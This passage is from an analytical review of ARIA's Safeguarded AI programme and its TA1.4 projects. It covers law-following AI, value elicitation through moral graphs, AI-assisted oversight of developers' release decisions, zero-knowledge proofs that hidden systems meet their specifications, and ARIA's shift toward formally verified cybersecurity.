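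That could work for an agent that has to act on the night, but the proof certificate must exist beforehand, so somebody has to write the exception in advance. It might allow the power station to exceed its hours only when a hospital would otherwise lose power. Parliament or a regulator with the right powers could write it. If the engineers wrote it on their own, they would in effect be amending the law.

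### Vague, silent and unjust laws

Having the agent predict how a court would rule also helps with vague law, because it ties the agent's interpretation to an institution with authority. The paper identifies several difficulties. The agent must not count on bribing the judge or hiding evidence, and many rules that bind governments are unlikely ever to reach a court. If thousands of agents follow the same ruling, a single judge could also change the behaviour of all of them overnight. The paper suggests sending such disputes first to a panel of judges drawn at random from across the country.

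Deciding how strictly an AI should follow the law is also a problem. People often resent perfect enforcement even of laws they support, such as traffic laws, and legislators may have written some rules without expecting full enforcement. O'Keefe and colleagues therefore don't ask for perfect obedience to every law. But the rate at which an AI may break the law is then another risk threshold, and statutes seldom state one.

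Where existing law has gaps, the proposal relies on legislatures to pass new laws for AI agents. This is sensible, but it gives up part of the proposal's appeal, which was that the authority already exists.

Unjust laws are a harder case. The Meaning Alignment Institute's *Model Integrity and Character* (2026) argues that trustworthy agents need integrity as well as compliance, and cites Adolf Eichmann, the Nazi official who organised deportations, as someone who lacked integrity. O'Keefe and colleagues grant that many immoral acts are legal and that law can compel immoral ones, but reply that law need not be the only constraint and that agents may still reason morally. So two of ARIA's teams disagree about how far to rely on compliance, which is much easier to test for than integrity.

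Taking specifications from law is more work when a system operates in more than one jurisdiction. A controller that trades electricity between Britain and France, for example, would have to satisfy the laws of both countries. The workshop report warns that many evaluations of legal AI apply to only one legal system.

It is also unclear who should answer for a breach. O'Keefe and colleagues would make the AI a "legal actor", with duties but not necessarily rights. Hernandez Delgado (2025), in *The Law-Following AI Framework*, looks for analogues in existing law, including one in Spain. Some workshop participants feared that treating AI as a legal actor would draw attention away from developers. Others said that a fair hearing would require giving the AI some rights, such as a right to appeal, and the report concedes that this seems correct.

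A reader of O'Keefe's original post, *Law-Following AI 1*, asked why law was needed, since an AI that follows human preferences would already obey any law that is a good idea in every circumstance. O'Keefe answered that an AI need not follow every law, and that most people would rather live among law-abiding agents than among agents that ignore the law. The reader's alternative also assumes that preferences are a good guide to what people want, an assumption Edelman and Lowe's team rejects.

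### What preferences leave out

ARIA calls their project "Field Building for Better Formal Models of Society". *Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of what is wrong with present models. Someone joins a social network hoping for meaningful connection. The recommendation system records clicks, the company counts daily users, and investors see quarterly revenue. Each of these is a model of what people want, but by the end the wish for connection has disappeared. The paper proposes "thick models of value", which would separate values from habits and outside pressure, represent shared norms, and keep the reasons that allow people to apply a value to a new case.

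In economics and much of AI, a utility function gives each outcome a number, and a person prefers outcomes with higher numbers. Preferences are usually required to be consistent. For example, anyone who prefers A to B and B to C must also prefer A to C. The paper's first objection is that this treats all motives alike. A person who puts career before family has the same ranking whether the cause is ambition or pressure from others. People also adapt to their circumstances, and the IEAI, a research institute in Munich, notes that preferences formed in constrained circumstances may not reflect what people would ideally want (IEAI 2026). Residents of a district with frequent blackouts may tell a panel that they accept them, and a rule based on that answer would give them the least protection.

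Economists have long known about such cases, and some would count only the choices people make when fully informed and free of addiction. Edelman and colleagues reply that someone must then decide what counts as full information or addiction, and that a theory of preferences cannot settle this. They are right, though their own models need similar decisions. The objection applies more strongly to clicks and purchases than to citizens' panels, which ask for considered answers.

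Their second objection is that a ranking contains no reasons, so it gives little guidance in a situation that nobody ranked. The third concerns norms. In a shortage, many households will use less electricity because they think everyone should, even though one household's saving makes almost no difference. A model of private preferences can only account for this with an invented personal reward, and a controller that didn't account for these savings might cut off more homes than necessary.

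The authors don't think plain text is enough either. An AI told to "be helpful" could give a student the answers to a take-home exam, refuse, or explain the ideas without the answers, and the instruction doesn't specify which.

### One preference and two specifications

Suppose a resident tells a panel that she would accept power cuts of up to four hours in return for a lower bill. Taken literally, this gives

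P(some home is without power for more than 4 hours this year) ≤ 0.001.

An interviewer asks why four hours. Her mother uses an electric oxygen machine, and she can take her to the community centre down the road, which has always kept its power. She cares that nobody is left without help. That suggests a different specification:

P(some home is without power while no refuge within a mile has any) ≤ 0.001.

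One controller handles shortages by cutting off the whole town for three hours, which meets the first specification but fails the second. Another cuts off half the homes for five hours but keeps every community centre running, so it fails the first and meets the second. The resident would probably prefer the second controller, although it breaks the only limit she stated.

But "a refuge within a mile" is the interviewer's translation. Another interviewer might have written that the telephone network must stay up, or that homes with medical equipment must never lose power. The resident should therefore check the formula against concrete cases, as a panel would.

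### An experiment, and the power of the modeller

The Meaning Alignment Institute first tested moral graph elicitation, a way of collecting people's values, with 500 Americans in 2023. A language model interviewed participants about difficult cases, such as how ChatGPT should advise a Christian girl considering an abortion, and asked what they would pay attention to when choosing a reply. Some who began with "Don't do it, as it says in the Bible" later named considerations such as the chance to consult trusted mentors. Participants then judged whether a person who moved from one value to another in that situation would become wiser. These judgments form a graph, from which an algorithm picks the values that the group considers wisest.

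Edelman and colleagues report that 89% of a representative sample of Americans thought both the process and its output were fair, even if their own value did not win. This is encouraging evidence that people accept the process and its output, but it doesn't show that the interviews recorded their values correctly. Nobody in the study wrote a specification for a physical system.

According to the Meaning Alignment Institute, OpenAI funded the 2024 paper on this work, which predates the ARIA project. The institute announced *Full-Stack Alignment* in July 2025 as the work of more than 30 researchers. That paper fits the ARIA project's aim of building a field, but its acknowledgments do not mention ARIA.

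The method gives a lot of power to whoever designs it. *Full-Stack Alignment* warns that when an AI helps people to express their wishes, it becomes hard to tell their own views from suggestions they accepted. An interview by a language model carries the same risk. The method's definition of values, "criteria, used in choice, which are not merely instrumental", is meant to exclude goals such as acquiring wealth. By that standard, a poor household's wish for a lower bill might not count. The interviewer could ask what the money is for and record "keeping the children warm", but that would omit the size of the bill, which affects the choice of ε.

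The authors answer that they constrain only the form of values and not their content, much as grammar leaves people free to say what they like. The example of the bill suggests that form and content are not so easily separated. Still, the authors define "value", which gives critics a definition they can at least contest. Ahmed, Birhane and colleagues (2026) complain in *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* that research on aligning AI with values rarely includes such a definition.

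### How much could a proof checker accept?

Some law is close to the form a specification needs. A limit of 500 hours a year is a statement about the world model, and a checker could verify a proof that the controller stays within it. Researchers have also represented legal arguments as symbolic graphs in areas such as American trade secret law and the ownership of wild animals. With such a graph for negligence, a checker could confirm that liability follows from a duty, a breach and the resulting harm. It could not confirm that there was a breach, because that depends on what care was reasonable, and people would have to define reasonable care as a number before the proof could begin.

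The work on values is less ready. Edelman and colleagues criticise plain-text instructions partly because nobody can prove that a system will follow them, but they describe their own alternative as "still mostly theoretical", with few implementations. In a moral graph, the links between values have a formal structure, so a checker could verify that the algorithm chose the right winner. But the values themselves are written in ordinary language, so somebody would have to work out what "nobody is left without help" requires of a grid controller, as the interviewer did.

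The closest thing to a checkable norm in the team's survey comes from models in which AI agents learn rules by watching a group. These models identify shared behaviour that individual desires don't explain and can turn it into constraints on what an agent may do, which a checker could use. But if human operators have always cut off the same poor district first, the method might learn that habit as a norm. To guard against this, Edelman and colleagues would require a norm to be accepted by the community or to come from a legitimate process, but a proof checker cannot establish either.

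## Governing developers, checking private systems, and the programme's change of plan

A specification limits what an AI system may do once someone runs it, but it doesn't govern the organisation that built the system and must decide whether to release it. Alex Petropoulos of the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, leads the TA1.4 project on how AI could help govern such organisations.

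### Overseeing an AI developer

Suppose a laboratory invents a method that finds proofs ten times faster and also finds flaws in other people's software. Publishing it would help engineers verify the power grid, but also help criminals attack it. The laboratory's directors must decide whether to publish, but they get most of their information from managers and researchers who may favour publication. Outside experts could advise the directors, but might leak the details they are shown.

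AI might help with both problems. The bylaws could require an AI reviewer to read every experimental record and send a list of possible misuses straight to the board, without letting managers edit it. A regulator could ask the reviewer whether any test had produced working malware, and get an answer without seeing the method. The reviewer could then erase what it had read, which a human inspector can't do.

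But somebody has to choose and configure the AI reviewer. If the laboratory uses its own model, the reviewer may share the faults it is supposed to find. If directors approve whatever the reviewer clears, the board has in effect delegated its authority to software. A safer rule might let the reviewer delay a release but never approve one.

These mechanisms illustrate the idea and are not results from Petropoulos's project, which does not seem to have published any. The Centre for Future Generations' *Alex Petropoulos* page describes work on how countries build technical expertise, from a "CERN for AI" to AI safety institutes.

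### The organisation that was to use the results

The obvious first user was the non-profit that ARIA planned to fund with £18m to run the machine learning area. In its April 2025 call, ARIA excluded for-profit companies and universities from running the area directly, though either could set up an affiliated non-profit with a separate board. That board's sole mission would be to ensure that decisions about developing and releasing the technology served society at large. The TA1.4 teams would look for weaknesses in how the non-profit made release decisions.

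ARIA admitted it did not know which governance structure was best. It asked applicants, for example, how they would choose and replace board members and how they would stop inventions from leaving the non-profit in a restructuring. Applicants also had to find at least £3.6m from other funders, who might also have wanted a say.

The timetable left little room for TA1.4 research to shape the founding documents. On 2 April 2025 ARIA was still selecting the TA1.4 teams or negotiating with them, and applicants' full governance plans were due on 1 October. Later changes would have been harder, because ARIA wanted features such as non-profit status to be as permanent as possible. Permanence protects an organisation from a future board that wants profits, but it also makes it harder for a board to change the structure in response to better research.

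### Proving a property of a hidden system

A developer may have good reasons to keep a system secret, such as protecting trade secrets or denying information to attackers. A regulator then needs a way to check that the system meets its specification without seeing the system. Pascal Berrang and Mirco Giacobbe at the University of Birmingham and Yang Zhang at CISPA, a German research centre, lead the TA1.4 project on this problem. They use zero-knowledge proofs, which convince a checker that a statement is true and reveal nothing else.

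In *Zero-Knowledge Model Checking*, Berrang, Giacobbe and colleagues (2026) combine such proofs with model checking, which checks whether a system behaves correctly in every possible run. They credit ARIA's programme and an Amazon research award. Their simplest method works roughly as follows.

Suppose a substation controller has lost contact with the control room, and the public specification requires that it never wait forever for a reply. The controller has five states: waiting with three steps left, waiting with two left, waiting with one left, reconnected, and running on backup. A public certificate numbers these states 3, 2, 1, 0 and 0. Every move from a waiting state must lead to a state with a lower number, and no state is numbered below zero, so the waiting has to end.

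The developer wants to hide which moves the controller can make.

1. The developer encodes the moves as a polynomial p. It equals 1 at points that stand for moves the controller can make, and 0 at points that stand for moves it can't.
2. The developer publishes a commitment to p, a short piece of data that reveals nothing about p but prevents the developer from switching to a different polynomial later.
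3. Both sides list the moves that would break the certificate. Of the 25 conceivable moves there are six, such as going from one step left back to three.
4. The developer proves that p equals 0 at all six points, so the controller cannot make any of those moves.

The last step relies on a fact from school algebra. If p is zero at the points e₁, …, e₆, then

p(x) = q(x)(x − e₁)(x − e₂)…(x − e₆)

for some polynomial q. The developer supplies a proof based on q, and the checker tests the equation at a single point that nobody knows. If the equation is false, its two sides agree at only a few out of an astronomical number of points, so a cheat will almost certainly fail.

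The proof reveals nothing about the other 19 moves. But the certificate is public, and it shows that the controller waits for at most three steps. Berrang and colleagues warn that in an extreme case the specification and certificate could reveal the whole system, and they leave open how to prevent this.

The method also needs someone to generate the unknown point, and anyone who kept a copy could forge proofs. Many parties can generate it together, and it stays secret as long as one of them is honest. If rival governments wanted to rely on such checks, each could insist on taking part.

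### What a check costs

The simple method has to list every state, so it suits only small systems. In the largest run that Berrang and colleagues completed with it, the model had about 3,600 states and described DHCP, the protocol that gives devices their network addresses. Preparing the lists took 31 minutes, the proof about one minute and the check 38 seconds.

They have another method for systems whose rules are linear inequalities. The computation it needs depends on the number of rules, not the number of states. With it they proved a property of a DHCP model with about two million states in 25 minutes and checked the proof in three. But it ran out of memory on a scheduler with only about 1,200 states, which required more than 38,000 separate conditions, while the simple method worked on that scheduler.

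None of these tests involved a neural network, and the specifications contained no probabilities. The authors expect the approach to extend in principle to probabilistic and physical systems, but the cryptography would first have to handle continuous quantities. The approach therefore can't yet check a limit such as the ε in the grid specification.

Other researchers have made more progress with neural networks. In *Certified but Private*, Zhong, Merbaum and colleagues (2026) proved a property of a hidden network with 2.9 million parameters in five minutes, and checking the proof took ten seconds. Earlier work on a related property could handle only about 100 parameters. The gain comes partly from doing the search for bounds on the network's behaviour outside the cryptographic proof, then proving only that the bounds hold. Barrier certificates also separate the search from the proof.

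The property, though, is only that small changes to one particular input do not change the network's answer. For a network that predicts power shortages, such a proof might show that slight meter errors on one December evening would not cancel a warning, but it would not cover the next evening. The largest open language models also have around a trillion parameters, more than 300,000 times as many.

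The network is also not fully hidden, because the checker knows its architecture. Guo, Guo and colleagues (2025) say in *Architecture-private Zero-knowledge Proof of Neural Networks* that most existing methods have this limitation. These methods would give little protection to a developer whose main secret is its network's design.

### Is it the same system?

A developer could commit to one controller, prove that it is safe, and then install an unsafe one. Someone therefore has to check that the controller in the substation matches the commitment.

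A developer could prove that each output came from the committed network. In the protocol of *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026), the developer also commits to the value of every neuron during a calculation. The checker picks a random path from the output back to the input and tests whether each neuron on the path has the value that its inputs and weights imply. This takes little computation, but one path can miss an error elsewhere, so the checker may need to test many. Alternatively, the developer could use hardware that runs only software matching the commitment, but this requires trusting the hardware's maker.

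Even if the systems match, the specification may be a bad one, like the outdated tax schedule that *Spec2Weights* (2026) gives as an example. Secrecy makes a bad specification harder to notice, so the more a developer hides, the more it matters who wrote the specification. For example, if a grid controller's code is public, a campaigner can read it and discover that it always cuts off the same district first. A campaigner who can see only the specification might not notice the pattern until after several blackouts.

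### ARIA changes course

ARIA never chose an organisation to run the machine learning area. In an interview ARIA published on 28 November 2025, Dalrymple said he had already thought it more likely than not that no applicant would win. General-purpose models were improving so fast that he expected many of the abilities the £18m was meant to fund would emerge anyway. When ARIA's chief technology officer asked, "What if we just stop it right now?", Dalrymple quickly agreed.

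The £18m went to the TA1 tools, which ARIA hopes AI companies' own models will learn to use. This is a good reason not to build specialised AI, but relying on those companies weakens TA1.4. ARIA could have made a sound process for release decisions a condition of an £18m grant, but it can't impose that condition on the companies whose models will now do the work.

ARIA then dropped the planned second phase of the applications area, which would have funded uses in fields such as energy and transport, and made cybersecurity the priority. It let existing projects finish. ARIA explained that the original plan assumed developers might not make high-risk AI openly available, in which case a gatekeeper could have become a safer way to offer it. Once anyone could use powerful models directly, demonstrating a safer route would do much less to prevent misuse.

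Ammann, who had worked on the programme since before it began, then took over as director, and Dalrymple became its technical adviser. ARIA promised that the TA1 teams' contracts, funding and objectives would stay the same.

ARIA's second programme thesis, published in May 2026, gives another reason for the change: timely international consensus on a gatekeeper had become "less likely". The programme now aims to make society more resilient, starting with software that is harder to attack. This needs much less cooperation, because a verified firewall protects its owner even if no one else cooperates, whereas a gatekeeper restrains only the AI systems whose developers accept it. But a firewall can't stop an AI system from misusing access that the firewall's owner has given it.

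ARIA has since funded eight cybersecurity projects with £22m, more than six times the TA1.4 budget.

### What TA1.4 is for now

The new thesis keeps TA1.4 and still covers how to find out and combine people's preferences, including when information about them is incomplete. It gives more attention to proofs that organisations can share with each other. A regulator should be able to accept a company's proof, and confirm that it applies to the system in question, without seeing confidential details. The thesis also covers how institutions can adopt the technology and remain accountable to the people they serve.

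Berrang and Giacobbe's work fits this agenda well. It may also suit the new cybersecurity focus, because their tests already use communication protocols and ARIA allows the applications teams to keep some of their work proprietary. Petropoulos's project fits less well, because the thesis covers accountability after the technology is deployed, and its section on TA1.4 no longer mentions decisions about whether to release it.

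ARIA judges TA1.4's success partly by whether specifications come close to what the affected public would endorse, but it doesn't say how to measure closeness. A panel could provide a rough measure by judging what a finished specification permits. However, the specifications the programme verifies will come from its cybersecurity teams. ARIA asks applicants for "clearly stated threat models and assumptions", and its summary of the call does not mention consulting the public. Unless someone connects TA1.4 with the cybersecurity teams, it could produce excellent research and still fail ARIA's test.

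Algorithms have kept the clearest route to use among the four kinds of result the original call wanted. ARIA wants its tools to help stakeholders state their requirements, and that software could include a rule for combining their answers. Theories can no longer guide training in the machine learning area, although AI companies may still use them. The change of plan did little harm to insights, because they need no particular user, but it is hard to tell whether anyone acts on them.

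The change of plan hurt the work on decision-making processes most, because the cancelled non-profit was supposed to use them. The non-profit was also supposed to maintain the toolkit's code from autumn 2027, and ARIA now lists the governance of this shared software among its open questions. Whoever controls the toolkit will influence which harms people can specify, and could adopt the processes instead.

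### Who is affected by a firewall?

After the change, Dalrymple's leading idea for a demonstration was a formally verified firewall. It would protect power grids, water systems and air traffic control, which now use the internet for connections that once ran over dedicated wires. The firewall's specification might require that no command reach a power grid's control network unless an authorised operator sent it.

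The case for public deliberation looks weaker here than it does for a rule about who loses power first, because hardly anyone would object to the firewall. But engineers still have to decide what it does when it cannot verify a command, which is again a choice between frequent small accidents and rare large ones. Suppose that blocking such commands stops a genuine emergency instruction once in 50 years, and a hospital loses power for an hour, while letting them through admits an attacker once in 500 years, who blacks out a whole region for a week.

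The grid company is the firewall's customer, but the patients and households who depend on the grid bear the risk. A company that consults only its customers about a security product would leave out those patients and households.

For other products, the affected public is much larger. ARIA says one aim of the new projects is to protect code on millions of Android devices. Many of their owners live outside Britain, so neither Parliament nor a British citizens' panel has authority to decide for them. The owners' interests may also differ. For example, if the proof covers only the newest phones, people who can't afford one won't benefit.

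### Where the six projects stand

ARIA (2024) planned for the TA1.4 projects to start in March 2025 and last up to 18 months. The AI & Democracy Foundation's 18-month award dates from April 2025, so it should have ended in October 2026. The others were probably due to finish around then. ARIA's *Funded projects* page still included TA1.4 in September 2026, but it is unclear whether ARIA extended any of the projects.

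| Team | Published work |
|---|---|
| AI & Democracy Foundation | A plan and an example guide to commissioning deliberations |
| Warwick | Papers on acceptable options and on mixtures that everyone accepts |
| Institute for Law & AI | A workshop report |
| Meaning Alignment Institute | A paper that fits the project but does not credit ARIA |
| Centre for Future Generations | None known from this project |
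| Birmingham and CISPA | A paper and prototype for zero-knowledge model checking |

Berrang and Giacobbe have also founded a non-profit, Zeroth Research, to continue this kind of work. On an undated homepage, Berrang describes the ARIA project as current. In *Developing the software infrastructure to make AI systems safe, with formal guarantees*, an appeal on the funding platform Manifund, Zeroth Research asks for a cash float because payments on two existing, unnamed grants are in arrears.

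ARIA had also set aside £1m for a later call, TA1.4 Phase 2, to study the effects of Safeguarded AI systems on society. In early December 2026, ARIA listed only the cybersecurity call as open and did not mention Phase 2. ARIA does not seem to have cancelled Phase 2 publicly, but it probably won't open the call, because in May it described TA1 as fully funded and said the unallocated money was for applications. The programme also ends in late 2027, which leaves about a year to choose researchers and study any effects.
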